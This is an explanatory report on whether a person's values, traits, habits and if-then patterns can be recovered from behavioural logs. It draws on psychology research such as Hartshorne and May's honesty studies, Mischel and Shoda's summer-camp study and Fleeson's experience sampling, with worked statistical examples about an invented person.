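# Recovering a person's stable values from records of their behaviour

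## What would it mean to recover a value from a record of behaviour?

Value inference means trying to work out what a person cares about from what they have done. It usually starts from a behavioural record, which is a log of someone's acts that a device or company makes without asking for their reasons. The log generally includes the time and place of each act. Shops log purchases, video services log viewing, and phones log movement. *Value Faces* (2026), which presents software that lets users inspect the values they display in different relationships, describes how platforms have long analysed such records to keep people engaged and target advertisements at them. Until recently, this analysis mostly required complex models that the platforms built and ran themselves. Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language, can now draw conclusions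 about a person from a mix of messages, searches and purchases without being trained for that task.

Conclusions drawn from a record of behaviour may not be about the person's values. Economists have studied how to infer preferences from choices, psychologists have studied how consistent people are across situations and years, and computer scientists have studied how to automate the inference. The three groups use some of the same words to mean different things.

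### One record, several explanations

Suppose an invented person, Ana, has two years of food orders, late-night viewing, work messages and gifts to charity recorded in her accounts and on her phone. The phone's location history shows that she is at home most evenings. There are at least five possible explanations for why she stays home, and they differ in what would lead her to go out instead.

| Why Ana stays at home | What would get her out more |
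|---|---|
| Value: she prizes quiet, and time to read | Very little; she would defend the evenings if work began to eat into them |
| Habit: she comes in, sits on the sofa and reaches for the remote | A new flat or new working hours, which would break the routine |
| Belief: she thinks the streets near her are dangerous after dark | Good evidence that they are safe |
| Money: an evening out costs more than she can spare | A pay rise |
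| Transport: the last bus leaves at seven | A later bus |

As long as Ana's circumstances stay the same, all five explanations predict the same log entries, and several may be true at once. The rest of the record helps a little. If her food orders get cheaper towards the end of each month, money becomes a more likely explanation, though her gifts to charity make it less likely.

### Values, traits, preferences, habits and dispositions

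The psychologist Shalom Schwartz gave the definition of a value that most researchers in his field now use. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023), a chapter from about 2003 on the European Social Survey's website, describes values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. Honesty is a value because it can matter at work, in sport and among friends, whereas a norm or an attitude usually concerns a specific act or object. People also rank their values, and the trade-off among them guides what they do. In Schwartz's example, going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of pleasure, independence and excitement. He therefore warns against inferring someone's priorities from answers to a few specific questions. A person who picks free speech as the country's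 most important goal may be tolerant, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government.

This report defines a value as something a person treats as worth pursuing or protecting across many situations and would stand by on reflection. Schwartz's definition doesn't include the requirement that the person would stand by it on reflection. We add it because it reflects why people care about values. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes the common intuition that values are what we really care about, while preferences depend on how we currently understand our options. Many log entries will show no sign of even a firm value because, as *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* explains, a value influences action only when the situation makes it relevant and the person considers it important.

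A trait is a person's typical level of some behaviour, thought or feeling, compared with other people. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) distinguish the trait of kindness, which is a tendency to act kindly, from valuing kindness, which is finding being kind an important motive. Traits and values often go together, and some psychologists regard values as little more than surface expressions of traits. But the two can differ, since Ana could be quieter than most people and wish she were livelier.

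A preference is a ranking of particular options, such as noodles over pizza or one job over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparison and notes that such rankings often depend on something more basic, such as a person's aims. Whether someone prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to heat a room or build a shelter. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference a "thin" concept. It can mean a readiness to choose one thing over another, a greater liking for it, or a considered judgement in its favour, but none of these senses includes the reason for the preference.

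Habits are the main alternative to values as an explanation of repeated behaviour. In *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) define a habit as an association in memory between a context and a response. It forms when someone repeats a rewarded act in stable surroundings, and afterwards the surroundings alone bring the act to mind. They open with the example of a professor who heads for the door he has used for years, although he knows that building work has closed it. In an experiment described in *Habits in Dual Process Models* (2023), cinema-goers with a popcorn habit ate as much stale popcorn as fresh, although they said they disliked the stale popcorn.

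Kruglanski and Szumowska reject this account. They hold that every human action serves some goal, so the professor must have had a leftover goal of using the old entrance. Wood and colleagues reply that no experiment could refute this view, because after ruling out one goal a researcher can always propose another. Inferring values from logs carries the same risk, since an analyst who assumes a purpose behind every act will find one. People may also do this when they explain their own behaviour. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* reports two studies, one of helping among 809 adults and one of coffee drinking among 112 American students. In both, habit strength predicted behaviour at least as well as moods and other inner states did, but the participants' own explanations emphasised the inner states.

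Values, traits and habits are all dispositions: lasting tendencies to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. The simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) is that an object has a disposition if it would respond in the given way were the condition to occur. Philosophers have found problem cases for this analysis, and two of them also apply to behavioural records. Packing material around a fragile glass masks its fragility by stopping it from breaking when struck. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it mimics fragility if a man who hates the sound of styrofoam tears it apart whenever someone taps it. Ana's seven o'clock bus could both mask a taste for company and mimic a taste for solitude.

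### Two families of method

In preference learning, an analyst fits a score to each option so that the scores account for a person's choices. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, analysts usually assume that the probability of a choice c is P(c) ∝ exp(β·U(c)), where U(c) is the expected value of the choice to the person and β sets how consistently the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows the person picks the best option almost every time. Suppose Ana's app offers her noodles and pizza on a hundred nights, and she orders noodles on 75 of them. The odds are three to one, so with β set to 1, noodles must score about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) higher than pizza. Inverse reinforcement learning extends the idea to sequences of actions by estimating a reward function, which represents what someone wants by giving a score to each action in each situation.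 Chatbot developers fit similar scores to people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and many recommender systems rest on the assumption that people find most rewarding what they are most likely to engage with. In every case the score reflects whatever drove the choice, so if Ana orders noodles because they are cheap, their low price contributes to the 1.1 difference.

Persona modelling aims to imitate the person. Some modellers give a language model material about someone, such as past answers, an interview or a log, and ask it to answer or act as that person would. Others train the model further on the material. Early work mostly simulated groups. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) cites, among others, a 2023 paper by Aher, Arriaga and Kalai on simulating many people to repeat studies of human subjects, and another from that year by Argyle and colleagues on using language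 models in place of human samples. Nobody has to write down a score for noodles, and the model can draw on what it has learned about people in general. The usual test is how well its output matches what the real person says or does. A faithful imitation of Ana will therefore stay in on Tuesday night, whatever her reason, and will reproduce her habits and mistakes along with anything she values.

### Three grades of success

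Researchers in both families say they have captured a person's preferences or values when they have done any of three quite different things.

1. Predicting more of the same behaviour in the same situations. Will Ana be at home next Tuesday?
2. Predicting behaviour in situations that the record does not contain. What will she do when a late bus starts running, or after she moves to a city where she knows nobody?
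3. Identifying what the person would endorse on reflection. With the facts in front of her and time to think, would Ana want her evenings to look like this?

A rule as crude as "the same as last week" can succeed at the first grade, but that does not guarantee success at the second. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Adams that shows why. Adams trained rats to press a lever for food, then put them off the food by pairing it with illness, away from the lever. Moderately trained rats stopped pressing, but extensively trained rats carried on. Both groups had pressed for the food before it lost its appeal, and no one could have told from a log of those presses which rats would stop.

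People who watch others tend to see a plan where there may only be a routine. Gershman and colleagues showed 264 adults a map on which a figure repeatedly took the shortest way between work and home, then opened a shortcut and asked what the figure would do. Of those who had seen the old route twice, 94% expected the figure to take the shortcut, as did 86% of those who had seen it eight times. Yet in earlier studies of virtual mazes, most participants who had repeated a route nine times overlooked half of the shortcuts that later became available. If designers build software that treats behaviour as planned, it will make the same error at scale.

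The second grade also faces what de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the value generalization problem. He would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but he has never had occasion to show it. Data on other people can fill some gaps, and Spotify predicts well which unfamiliar bands a listener will like. Such statistics don't help when a situation is highly personal or unprecedented. His solution relies on the connections between a person's values. Someone who gets a flu jab probably does so to avoid flu, which lets us infer how she would feel about other things that affect her health. In his formula, the value of an outcome is its worth in itself plus the difference she believes it makes to the chances of other things she cares about, weighted by how much she values them. Suppose flu counts as −100 for her and she believes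 the jab cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. The jab is then worth 15.

This is a good account of how people guess what strangers want, and it gives a machine a starting point in cases nobody has met before. But it requires knowing the person's beliefs. How much a flu jab is worth to someone depends on what they believe about the risk, and if their employer insists on jabs, getting one may reveal nothing about their view of flu. Ana's log records how she spends her evenings but not what she thinks of the streets outside. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that a model that lacks the reasons behind a person's preferences is unlikely to extend those preferences to new options in ways the person would endorse.

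Their word "endorse" already belongs to the third grade. De Font-Reaulx ends with a man who smokes only because he wrongly believes it does little harm. A model might predict his smoking in every new town and job, and so succeed completely at the second grade, yet miss that he would reject the habit if he knew the facts. Philosophers call the preferences a person would have after thorough deliberation, calm and fully informed, with no errors of reasoning, her "ideally considered" preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there seems to be no easy way to derive these from her actual preferences and circumstances. Later behaviour doesn't settle the matter either, because people act against their considered judgement. For the same reason, knowing what Ana would endorse may be a poor guide to what she will do next Tuesday. She may sincerely want to see more of her friends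 and still watch television until one in the morning.

### Why the difference matters for AI

A system that picks the next song can do its job at the first grade. An assistant that answers Ana's messages, books her travel or spends her money will meet situations that her log does not cover. The more such a system can affect, the more of her values it has to get right. In some uses, the person cannot correct a wrong guess. De Font-Reaulx, for example, mentions a proposal to predict the treatment preferences of patients who have lost the capacity to decide.

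The gap between the second grade and the third does the most damage when developers train AI systems on large numbers of people's choices. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that efforts to align AI systems with human wishes or values rely heavily on what users' clicks suggest they want. Such preferences can be misinformed or harmful. They can also be adaptive, meaning that people learn to want what they can get. Ana, for example, may have stopped wanting evenings out in the years when she could not afford them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes between the preferences people reveal in their choices, the preferences they would have under ideal conditions, their interests, and their values. He argues that no amount of data on existing choices can make a system ethical, since people may be mistaken in what they choose.

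Alignment researchers have been slow to distinguish values from preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use preferences in their place. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) likewise finds that alignment researchers rarely address the difference explicitly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop aligning assistants with individual preferences and instead have them follow standards for their role that the people concerned have agreed on. A good assistant would still need some idea of what the person it works for is trying to achieve.

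### Correlation, variance and reliability

Much of the evidence consists of correlations, and a small invented example can explain what a correlation is. Here are the evenings that Ana and four colleagues spent at home in two successive weeks.

| | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 5 |
| Boris | 5 | 6 |
| Chen | 4 | 4 |
| Dara | 3 | 2 |
| Emil | 2 | 3 |

The average is 4 in both weeks. A correlation measures how far people who are above average on one count are also above average on the other. To calculate it, we multiply each person's distance from the average in the first week by their distance in the second (for Ana, 2 × 1) and add up the results, which gives 8. If everyone had repeated the first week exactly, the total would have been 10, so the correlation is 8/10, or 0.8. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of numbers lie exactly on a rising straight line,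 0 means that they have no straight-line relation, and a negative correlation means that people who are high on one count tend to be low on the other. If all five people had spent one more evening at home in the second week, the correlation would still be 0.8, because changes that everyone shares don't affect it.

Variance measures how much people differ. It is the average squared distance from the mean, and in each week it equals 2. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance that one measure accounts for in the other. Here, the best straight-line prediction of the second week from the first accounts for 64% of the variance between the five people. Squaring makes modest correlations look small, since a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variance.

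Reliability is how closely a measure's results agree when researchers repeat it on people who have not changed. If the five colleagues and their lives were the same in both weeks, then 0.8 is the reliability of a single week's count, and it falls short of 1 because of chance events such as a cancelled dinner or a cold. Averaging over more weeks lets these accidents cancel out, and by the standard formula two weeks together would have a reliability of about 0.89. Reliability also limits how well any model can predict behaviour. The retest figure, 0.8 here, serves as a ceiling, so a persona model whose forecasts correlate at 0.6 with the second week has done better than it would seem if the maximum were 1. The ceiling is approximate, because a forecaster who knew each person's true average would avoid the first week's accidents and could reach about 0.89, the square root of 0.8.

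*Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* reviews a study of Dutch students that divided the variance in each of five broad traits by its source. Lasting differences between people accounted for about 20%, the situation for about 12%, and each person's own way of varying across situations for about another 20%.

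## How consistent is a person's behaviour from one situation to the next?

Ana's log covers her flat, her office and her phone. Anyone who uses it to predict what she will do elsewhere assumes that something about a person stays the same from one situation to the next. Psychologists argued about this for much of the twentieth century in the person-situation debate. Trait psychologists held that lasting characteristics largely determine what a person does, and situationists held that the immediate circumstances do.

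The two sides disagreed about cross-situational consistency, which is the extent to which people who do something more than others in one situation also do it more than others in another. Krahe, in *Personality and Social Psychology*, calls this relative consistency. Absolute consistency would mean that a person acts the same way everywhere, and even defenders of traits reject that idea. Both sides knew, for example, that people talk more at parties than at funerals.

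### Ten thousand schoolchildren

In the 1920s many American schools taught character on the assumption that a child who learned honesty in the classroom would also be honest elsewhere. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested this in a five-year project that John D. Rockefeller funded. According to Fairchild (2006), Hartshorne and May's 1928 volume on deceit drew on 10,865 pupils, who spent an average of four hours each on the tests.

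The tests gave children a chance to cheat, lie or steal, apparently without risk. In one, pupils took a 120-item vocabulary test. The researchers collected the papers, copied every answer, and in a later lesson handed back the originals with an answer key so that the children could mark their own work. Pupils who raised their scores by changing answers had cheated. In another test, children tried to solve a puzzle with their eyes shut. In one version, the chance of succeeding three times in a row without peeping was 1 in 4,096, so a child who did so had almost certainly looked. Other tests used athletic contests, party games, homework and opportunities to take money. To measure lying, the researchers asked the children whether they had cheated.

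Krahe reports that the correlations between the measures ran from −0.003 to 0.312, so even the most closely related pair shared less than a tenth of their variance. Hartshorne and May concluded that children have no general disposition to be honest or dishonest, and that deceit depends mainly on the situation. May told a conference in 1928 that habits transfer only between situations that share elements.

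This study is closer to a behavioural record than most of the evidence in the debate, because the researchers observed what children did and didn't ask why. It also concerns honesty, which many people would call a value. But the researchers decided which acts belonged together. Gordon Allport objected in 1937 that the same act can mean different things to different children. A child might lie to escape punishment but never steal, because she has plenty of pocket money. She looks inconsistent only if lying and stealing are both classed as dishonesty.

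An analyst who sorts a log into categories runs the same risk. He might count both Ana's gifts to charity and her covering a colleague's shift as generosity, when she sees the first as a duty and the second as a favour she hopes will be returned. Allport also pointed out that a correlation describes a whole sample. Krahe imagines four people, two who change sharply between situations and two who hardly change. Their rank order shifts and the correlation drops, although half of them are consistent.

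### Mischel's challenge

Theodore Newcomb got a similar result with a different kind of behaviour. For a study published in 1929, he collected daily records of how 51 boys at a summer camp behaved in 21 situations, including how much each boy talked at table and how often he played alone. He wanted to know whether some boys were generally more outgoing than others. The average correlation between situations was about 0.14. Mischel recalls in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (2004) that the result shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to leave the study of personality for social psychology.

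Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* reviewed decades of research on this question and intensified the debate. Fleeson reports in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* that the correlations between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another were never higher than about 0.3 to 0.4. Correlations between personality questionnaires and behaviour rarely exceeded the same range. Psychologists came to associate the book with the figure 0.30, which is closer to an upper limit than to an average.

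Suppose the correlation between how much people talk at parties and how much they talk in seminars is 0.30, and that both follow a bell curve. If we pick two people at random, the one who talks more at the party will also talk more in the seminar about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Mischel and Philip Peake then partly met Allport's first objection with a study published in 1982. Over a semester, they observed conscientious and friendly behaviour among 63 students at a college in the American Midwest, in settings that included classrooms, dormitories and the library. Undergraduates at the college had decided beforehand which acts and settings counted as conscientious. Students behaved much the same way in similar situations, but their rankings shifted a great deal between different kinds of situation, so a student could be well above average in one and well below it in another.

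The study also suggests why people seem more consistent to themselves than they are. Students' opinions of their own consistency were strongly related to how steadily they behaved in similar situations, but unrelated to how much their behaviour varied between different ones. Someone who is punctual for every lecture may well think of herself as punctual, even if she hands in all her essays late. Krahe's review of the wider evidence finds a similar gap. Ratings by people who know someone well give convincing evidence of consistency, while objective records of behaviour in tests and laboratories give erratic results. The objective records are more relevant to logs, which also record what people did rather than how they are described.

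### Two replies

Seymour Epstein made the first reply in 1979. He thought other defenders of traits had mostly speculated that better studies would find stability. He accepted that single acts correlate weakly, but treated the variation between them largely as measurement error, which averaging over enough occasions would remove. Averages are far more stable than single acts, and Mischel never denied it. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, compare an average to a climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful, but a meteorologist who studied only such averages would give up on forecasting the weather.

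David Funder and Daniel Ozer replied in 1983 by asking how strongly situations affect behaviour. Social psychologists usually reported whether average behaviour differed between two experimental conditions, which made their results hard to compare with correlations. Funder and Ozer converted the results of well-known experiments into correlations and got values of about 0.3 to 0.4. The value was about 0.4 for Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks.

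This undermined the argument that a correlation of 0.30 is too small to matter, since by that standard the effects of the most famous situations in psychology would also be too small. It doesn't show that persons and situations are equally important in general, because the effect of a situation depends on how different the experimenter makes the conditions. Single acts also remain just as hard to predict, since a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variance in what people did.

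### Many levels in one person

William Fleeson measured how much a person's behaviour varies. His participants carried handheld computers for a few weeks and, several times a day, rated from 1 to 7 how well each of five broad traits, such as extraversion, described their current behaviour. In a typical study, one person's scores on a trait varied more between occasions than average scores varied between people. Behaviour was as changeable as emotion, which most people think of as a passing state. Gori, Dewey and colleagues (2022), in *How Stable, Really?*, summarise later studies by Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher in which the typical participant also regularly showed most levels of most of the traits.

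Yet each person's average hardly changed from week to week. Fleeson found that the correlation between participants' average scores in one week and their averages in another was typically about 0.9. People also differed reliably in how much their behaviour varied. He concluded that the situationists were right about what a person does at a given moment and the trait psychologists were right about what she does on the whole.

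Another way to express the finding is as the share of variance in momentary scores that lies between people rather than within them. This share is also the expected correlation between two scores taken from the same person at random moments. In *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work that put it at 0.18 to 0.33, depending on the trait. Their own figures are higher, at 0.48 to 0.58 among 1,596 German-speaking adults who sent in 72,211 reports from daily life, and 0.29 to 0.56 among 186 students who met online for standardised group discussions.

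Part of the difference may come from the questions. Fleeson and Gallagher asked about behaviour in the previous half hour, whereas Bauditz and colleagues asked how well words such as "hardworking" described the participants at that moment. A person who thinks of herself as hardworking may say the word describes her even while she is lying on the sofa. *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being* notes that researchers still disagree about what averages of such ratings measure. A phone log does not depend on self-image, but it does not directly measure how outgoing or hardworking someone was being.

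Fleeson's correlation of 0.9 may also partly reflect how stable his participants' circumstances were. Most people have the same job, family and journey to work from one week to the next.

### What averaging does to a weak correlation

A simple model shows how a correlation of 0.15 between single acts, close to Newcomb's figure, can go with a very high correlation between averages. Let t be a person's lasting level of some behaviour, measured from the average for everyone. Let e be everything else that affected one act, including the situation, her mood, chance and errors in the record. Her score on that act is

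x = t + e

We can choose units so that the variance of x between people is 1. If e on one act is unrelated to t and to e on every other act, then two acts by the same person have only t in common. Their correlation is therefore the variance of t, which must be 0.15. The remaining 0.85 is the variance of e.

If we now average 20 acts, the variance of the lasting level t stays at 0.15, because t is the same in all of them. The accidents partly cancel out, so their variance falls to 0.85/20, or 0.0425. The variance of the average is the sum of the two, 0.1925. Two such averages, from different sets of 20 acts, have only t in common, so they correlate at 0.15/0.1925, or about 0.78.

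For any number of acts n and any correlation r between single acts, the correlation between two averages is

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists have used since the early twentieth century. It also accounts for Fleeson's result. If people make 35 reports in a week, five a day, and single reports correlate at 0.18 to 0.33, the formula gives a correlation of 0.88 to 0.95 between weekly averages.

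Predicting one new act is much harder, because averaging the record doesn't remove the accidents from the new act. The average of 20 acts and the new act again share a variance of 0.15. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is about 0.44 for the average and 1 for the new act. Dividing 0.15 by both gives a correlation of about 0.34. As the record grows, the variance of the average shrinks toward 0.15, and the correlation rises toward an upper limit of 0.15/√0.15 = √0.15, or about 0.39.

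| Acts in the record | Correlation with the average of as many new acts | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.39 |

Most of the improvement in predicting a single act comes from the first 20 entries in a person's record. At best, a forecaster who compares two people picks the one who will show more of a behaviour on a given occasion about 63% of the time. When predicting who will show more of it on average across 20 acts, even a forecaster with only 20 entries per person is right about 78% of the time.

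The ceiling on prediction is higher when a person's single acts are more alike. The shares of variance that Bauditz and colleagues cite from earlier work would give a ceiling between 0.42 and 0.57, and their own figures from daily life would give one between 0.69 and 0.76. These ceilings apply to predicting how people will describe themselves at a given moment, which may be easier than predicting what they will do.

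The model makes several assumptions:

- The person's level stays the same from the start of the record to the new act. This is more doubtful over years than over weeks.
- Every act reflects that level equally well. Allport's child, who lies but has no reason to steal, breaks this assumption.
- The new act comes from the same range of situations as the recorded ones. A year without danger won't show who is brave.
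- The accidents are unrelated from one act to the next.
- The forecaster uses only the average, and ignores what kind of situation the new act belongs to.

### What a long log gives as an average

The assumption that accidents are unrelated often fails for logs, because they record the same few situations repeatedly. If Ana's log covers only her office, part of what the model treats as accident is her own lasting way of responding to that office, and averaging over more days doesn't remove it. If such personal responses account for about as much variance as lasting differences between people, as they did in the Dutch study of students, her response to the office has a variance of 0.15, the same as t.

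The average of a very long office log then has a variance of 0.30. It correlates at √0.30, or about 0.55, with one more act at the office, but at only 0.15/√0.30, or about 0.27, with one act somewhere else. The average of five acts, each from a different situation, would do about as well at predicting an act somewhere else. A log with ten thousand entries can therefore be a very small sample of situations.

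Long logs are still useful for comparing people and predicting totals. If many people's logs cover a similar mix of situations, their averages will reliably show who goes out more, spends more or answers messages faster, and roughly how much each person will do in total next month. The logs will also show whose behaviour is steady and whose is erratic. A shop can use such averages to decide how much food to stock. Averages are less useful when an assistant has to decide whether Ana would want to accept a particular invitation, because the assistant has to predict a single act.

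The ceiling limits how well an average can distinguish one person from another, not how often a forecast is right. If Ana stays at home nine evenings in ten, a program that always predicts "at home" will be right 90% of the time while her routine lasts. But if all her colleagues do the same, the prediction doesn't distinguish her from them. To exceed the ceiling, a forecaster has to use the situation as well as the person, for instance by finding if-then patterns, which are a person's own repeated ways of responding to particular kinds of situation.

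A person's average can also reflect their circumstances, which makes it harder to read as a sign of what they value. Hartshorne and May put children in the same situations, so any differences that lasted from test to test came from the children and their lives outside the tests. In a log, any circumstance that affects one person day after day, such as Ana's early last bus, also becomes part of t.

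## Do people have stable if-then patterns, and can a log reveal them?

An average doesn't show when a person behaves in a certain way. Two children may shout at others equally often, one when an adult tells him off and the other when another child tries to make friends. A teacher who knows only their averages can't tell them apart or predict when either will shout. The best-known test of whether people have stable if-then patterns like these took place at a summer camp.

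### The summer-camp study

In 1994, Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright published an analysis of patterns of behaviour in children aged 7 to 13 at a residential camp. According to Mischel and Shoda, observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks.

Earlier researchers had mostly sorted behaviour by place or activity, such as the dining hall or woodwork. Shoda and his colleagues first found out how people at the camp sorted it. They asked children and staff to tell them everything about particular children, recorded the answers, and picked out the conditions that speakers attached to their descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Two distinctions stood out: whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant, and whether the other person was an adult or a child. The researchers then chose five situations that observers could record as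 they happened:

- Another child teased, provoked or threatened the child.
- An adult warned the child.
- An adult gave the child "time out", which meant a spell away from the group's activity.
- Another child made a friendly approach.
- An adult praised the child.

For each situation, the researchers worked out how often the children as a group responded with a behaviour such as verbal aggression. They then expressed each child's score as a distance from the group average, in standard deviations. A child who scored 1 for "teased" was one standard deviation more aggressive when teased than the average child. This removes the effect that teasing has on everyone. A child's five scores, one for each situation, make up a profile.

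Finally, they divided each child's encounters into two separate samples, made a profile from each, and correlated the two profiles. This is the same calculation as for the five colleagues' evenings at home, but with five situations instead of five people and a separate correlation for each child. The correlation depends on whether a child's profile rises and falls in the same situations in both samples, not on how aggressive he is overall. If behaviour depended only on general traits, the typical effect of each situation, and chance, these correlations would average about zero.

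| Behaviour | Average profile correlation, all five situations | Average profile correlation, three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Physical aggression | Not calculated | 0.32 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Prosocial talk | 0.19 | 0.20 |

All the averages for the five situations were significantly above zero. The researchers left physical aggression out of this analysis because almost no child hit anyone after being praised. The averages for the three unpleasant situations are a stricter test, because a child who merely reacts badly to anything unpleasant would have no stable pattern among them. These averages were still significantly above zero for aggression and compliance, but those for whining and prosocial talk could be due to chance.

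Mischel and Shoda illustrate the results with two children. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than others when an adult warned him, and less aggressive than average when another child approached him in a friendly way. His two profiles correlated at 0.89. Child 28 was most aggressive, relative to the others, when another child was friendly, and his profiles correlated at 0.49. Correlations for single children are unreliable, since one based on five points will reach 0.5 by chance about one time in five. The evidence is in the averages for the whole group, which show that the patterns were real but far from fixed.

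Observers recorded what the children did, so the study is more relevant to behavioural records than a questionnaire would be. But they also noted the type of each encounter, such as a warning or a friendly approach, and few logs contain that. The study is weaker evidence about values. Of the behaviours listed, prosocial talk comes closest to expressing a value, and its pattern was the least stable.

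Mischel and Shoda found a similar result among the college students whose conscientious behaviour Mischel and Peake had observed. The average profile correlation was close to 0.5 for students who thought of themselves as consistent and negligible for the others. The student who is punctual for lectures but not with essays may therefore be right to call herself consistent.

### Goals, beliefs and feelings behind a pattern

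Mischel and Shoda explain these patterns with a theory that they call the cognitive-affective personality system. It describes a person as a network of five kinds of unit:

- ways of interpreting oneself, other people and events
- expectations and beliefs
- feelings
- goals and values
- skills and plans for acting

Features of a situation activate some of these units, which then activate or suppress others until the person acts. Someone waiting for medical test results may notice signs of danger and interpret them as a threat to her health. This makes her anxious, so she looks for more signs. If she also believes she can't control what happens, she expects the worst and begins to protect herself. Another person in the same waiting room may notice the same signs and feel little, because his units connect differently.

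On this theory, the connections in a person's network stay largely the same across situations, but different situations activate different parts of the network. Mischel and Shoda imagine one person who gets irritated when others ignore her and another who gets irritated when others tell him personal stories. She will be irritable in a quiet office and he will be irritable in a talkative one, even if they are equally irritable on average.

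To check that such a system could produce the patterns, they simulated 100 people who differed only in their connections, and put them through 15 situations. The simulated people's profiles had an average stability of 0.66. Some profiles were also higher on average than others, although no unit in the program stood for a general trait. The simulation shows that one mechanism can produce both lasting averages and lasting patterns, but not that people work this way, and the 0.66 figure depends on how much randomness the programmers put in. The theory is also flexible enough that a psychologist could draw a network to fit almost any pattern after seeing it.

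If the theory is roughly right, values are only one of several things that produce an if-then pattern. Suppose Ana answers within minutes when a colleague asks for help, but takes a day when her manager asks for a progress report. She may care about helping people, expect the manager to criticise her, or find reports hard to write. These explanations predict different behaviour if she gets a kinder manager. An analyst can still learn more from the pattern than from her average reply time, because the pattern makes some explanations unlikely. If she were slow only because she rarely checks her phone, she would be slow with everyone.

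### Later tests

Most later researchers have asked people about their own lives instead of watching them. Participants rate their current behaviour several times a day, as Fleeson's did, but they also rate the situation they are in. Researchers use these ratings to estimate what they call contingencies, such as how much more outgoing a person reports being when she finds a situation more sociable.

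In five such studies, with 952 participants and 32,052 reports, people differed substantially in their contingencies. The estimates had an average reliability of 0.47, and the contingencies had an average short-term stability of 0.43 after correction for measurement error. The contingencies were only weakly and inconsistently related to participants' average behaviour or to their scores on personality questionnaires. An analyst therefore has to observe a person's contingencies directly rather than infer them from traits.

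It is hard for studies of daily life to separate how people respond to situations from which situations they meet. Bauditz and colleagues call the first construal and the second contact. Two commuters in the same traffic jam have the same contact, but their construal may differ if one feels trapped while the other enjoys the music. In ordinary life, their contact may differ too, because one of them may sit in more traffic jams.

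One solution is to give everyone the same situations. *Distinguishing Four Types of Person × Situation Interactions* (Kuper, von Garrel and colleagues, 2024) did this in two online studies, one with 622 people and 62 pictures and the other with 818 people and 62 first-person videos. People differed a great deal in how they responded to particular pictures and videos, beyond what their general tendencies and the typical effect of each picture or video would predict. The researchers tried to explain these if-then patterns by combining people's broad traits with features of the situations, but the effects were very small.

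Bauditz and colleagues also found that links between people's perceptions and their behaviour persisted when everyone took part in the same kind of online discussion, which suggests that how people interpret a situation matters a great deal. In daily life, the links varied with who people were with, where they were and what they were doing, and a few changed direction. A rule such as "if the situation is sociable, people are more outgoing" may therefore be too simple, since an evening with friends and a meeting with clients can be equally sociable.

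Almost all of this later evidence consists of people's descriptions of themselves. According to *Individual Differences in Situational Contingencies as Personality Variables*, a project summary from the DFG, Germany's main research funder, earlier work on contingencies relied almost exclusively on a single method, often self-report. When the same person rates both the situation and her behaviour, a bad mood can affect both ratings and create a link between them. The camp study avoided this problem because observers did the recording.

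### A separate model for each person

If patterns differ between people, it may make sense to fit a separate model to each person. Beck and Jackson (2022), in *Personalized Prediction of Behaviors and Experiences*, tried this with 104 students at an American university, who completed an average of 57 reports each, mostly over two weeks. The students rated their current personality and mood, ticked the events of the past hour, and described the situation. They also ticked whether they had been lonely, had procrastinated or had studied. For each student, the researchers used the first three quarters of the reports to build models that predicted, from up to 68 variables, what the student would report roughly four hours later. They tested the models on the last quarter.

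Average accuracy was 87% for loneliness, 82 to 83% for procrastination and 77 to 79% for studying, depending on the statistical method. These figures overstate how well the models predict, because always predicting the more common outcome can also give high accuracy, as with the program that is right 90% of the time by always predicting that Ana is at home. A fairer measure is how often the model gives a higher probability to an occasion when the student procrastinated than to one when she didn't. Guessing would score 50%. On this measure, the models averaged about 70% for procrastination, 70 to 76% for loneliness and 63 to 68% for studying.

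Even these figures may be somewhat high, because they describe each student's best-performing set of predictors. The test covered only about 14 reports per student, so some sets will have come out best partly by luck. The study also doesn't show how much better a personal model predicts than a single model fitted to all the students.

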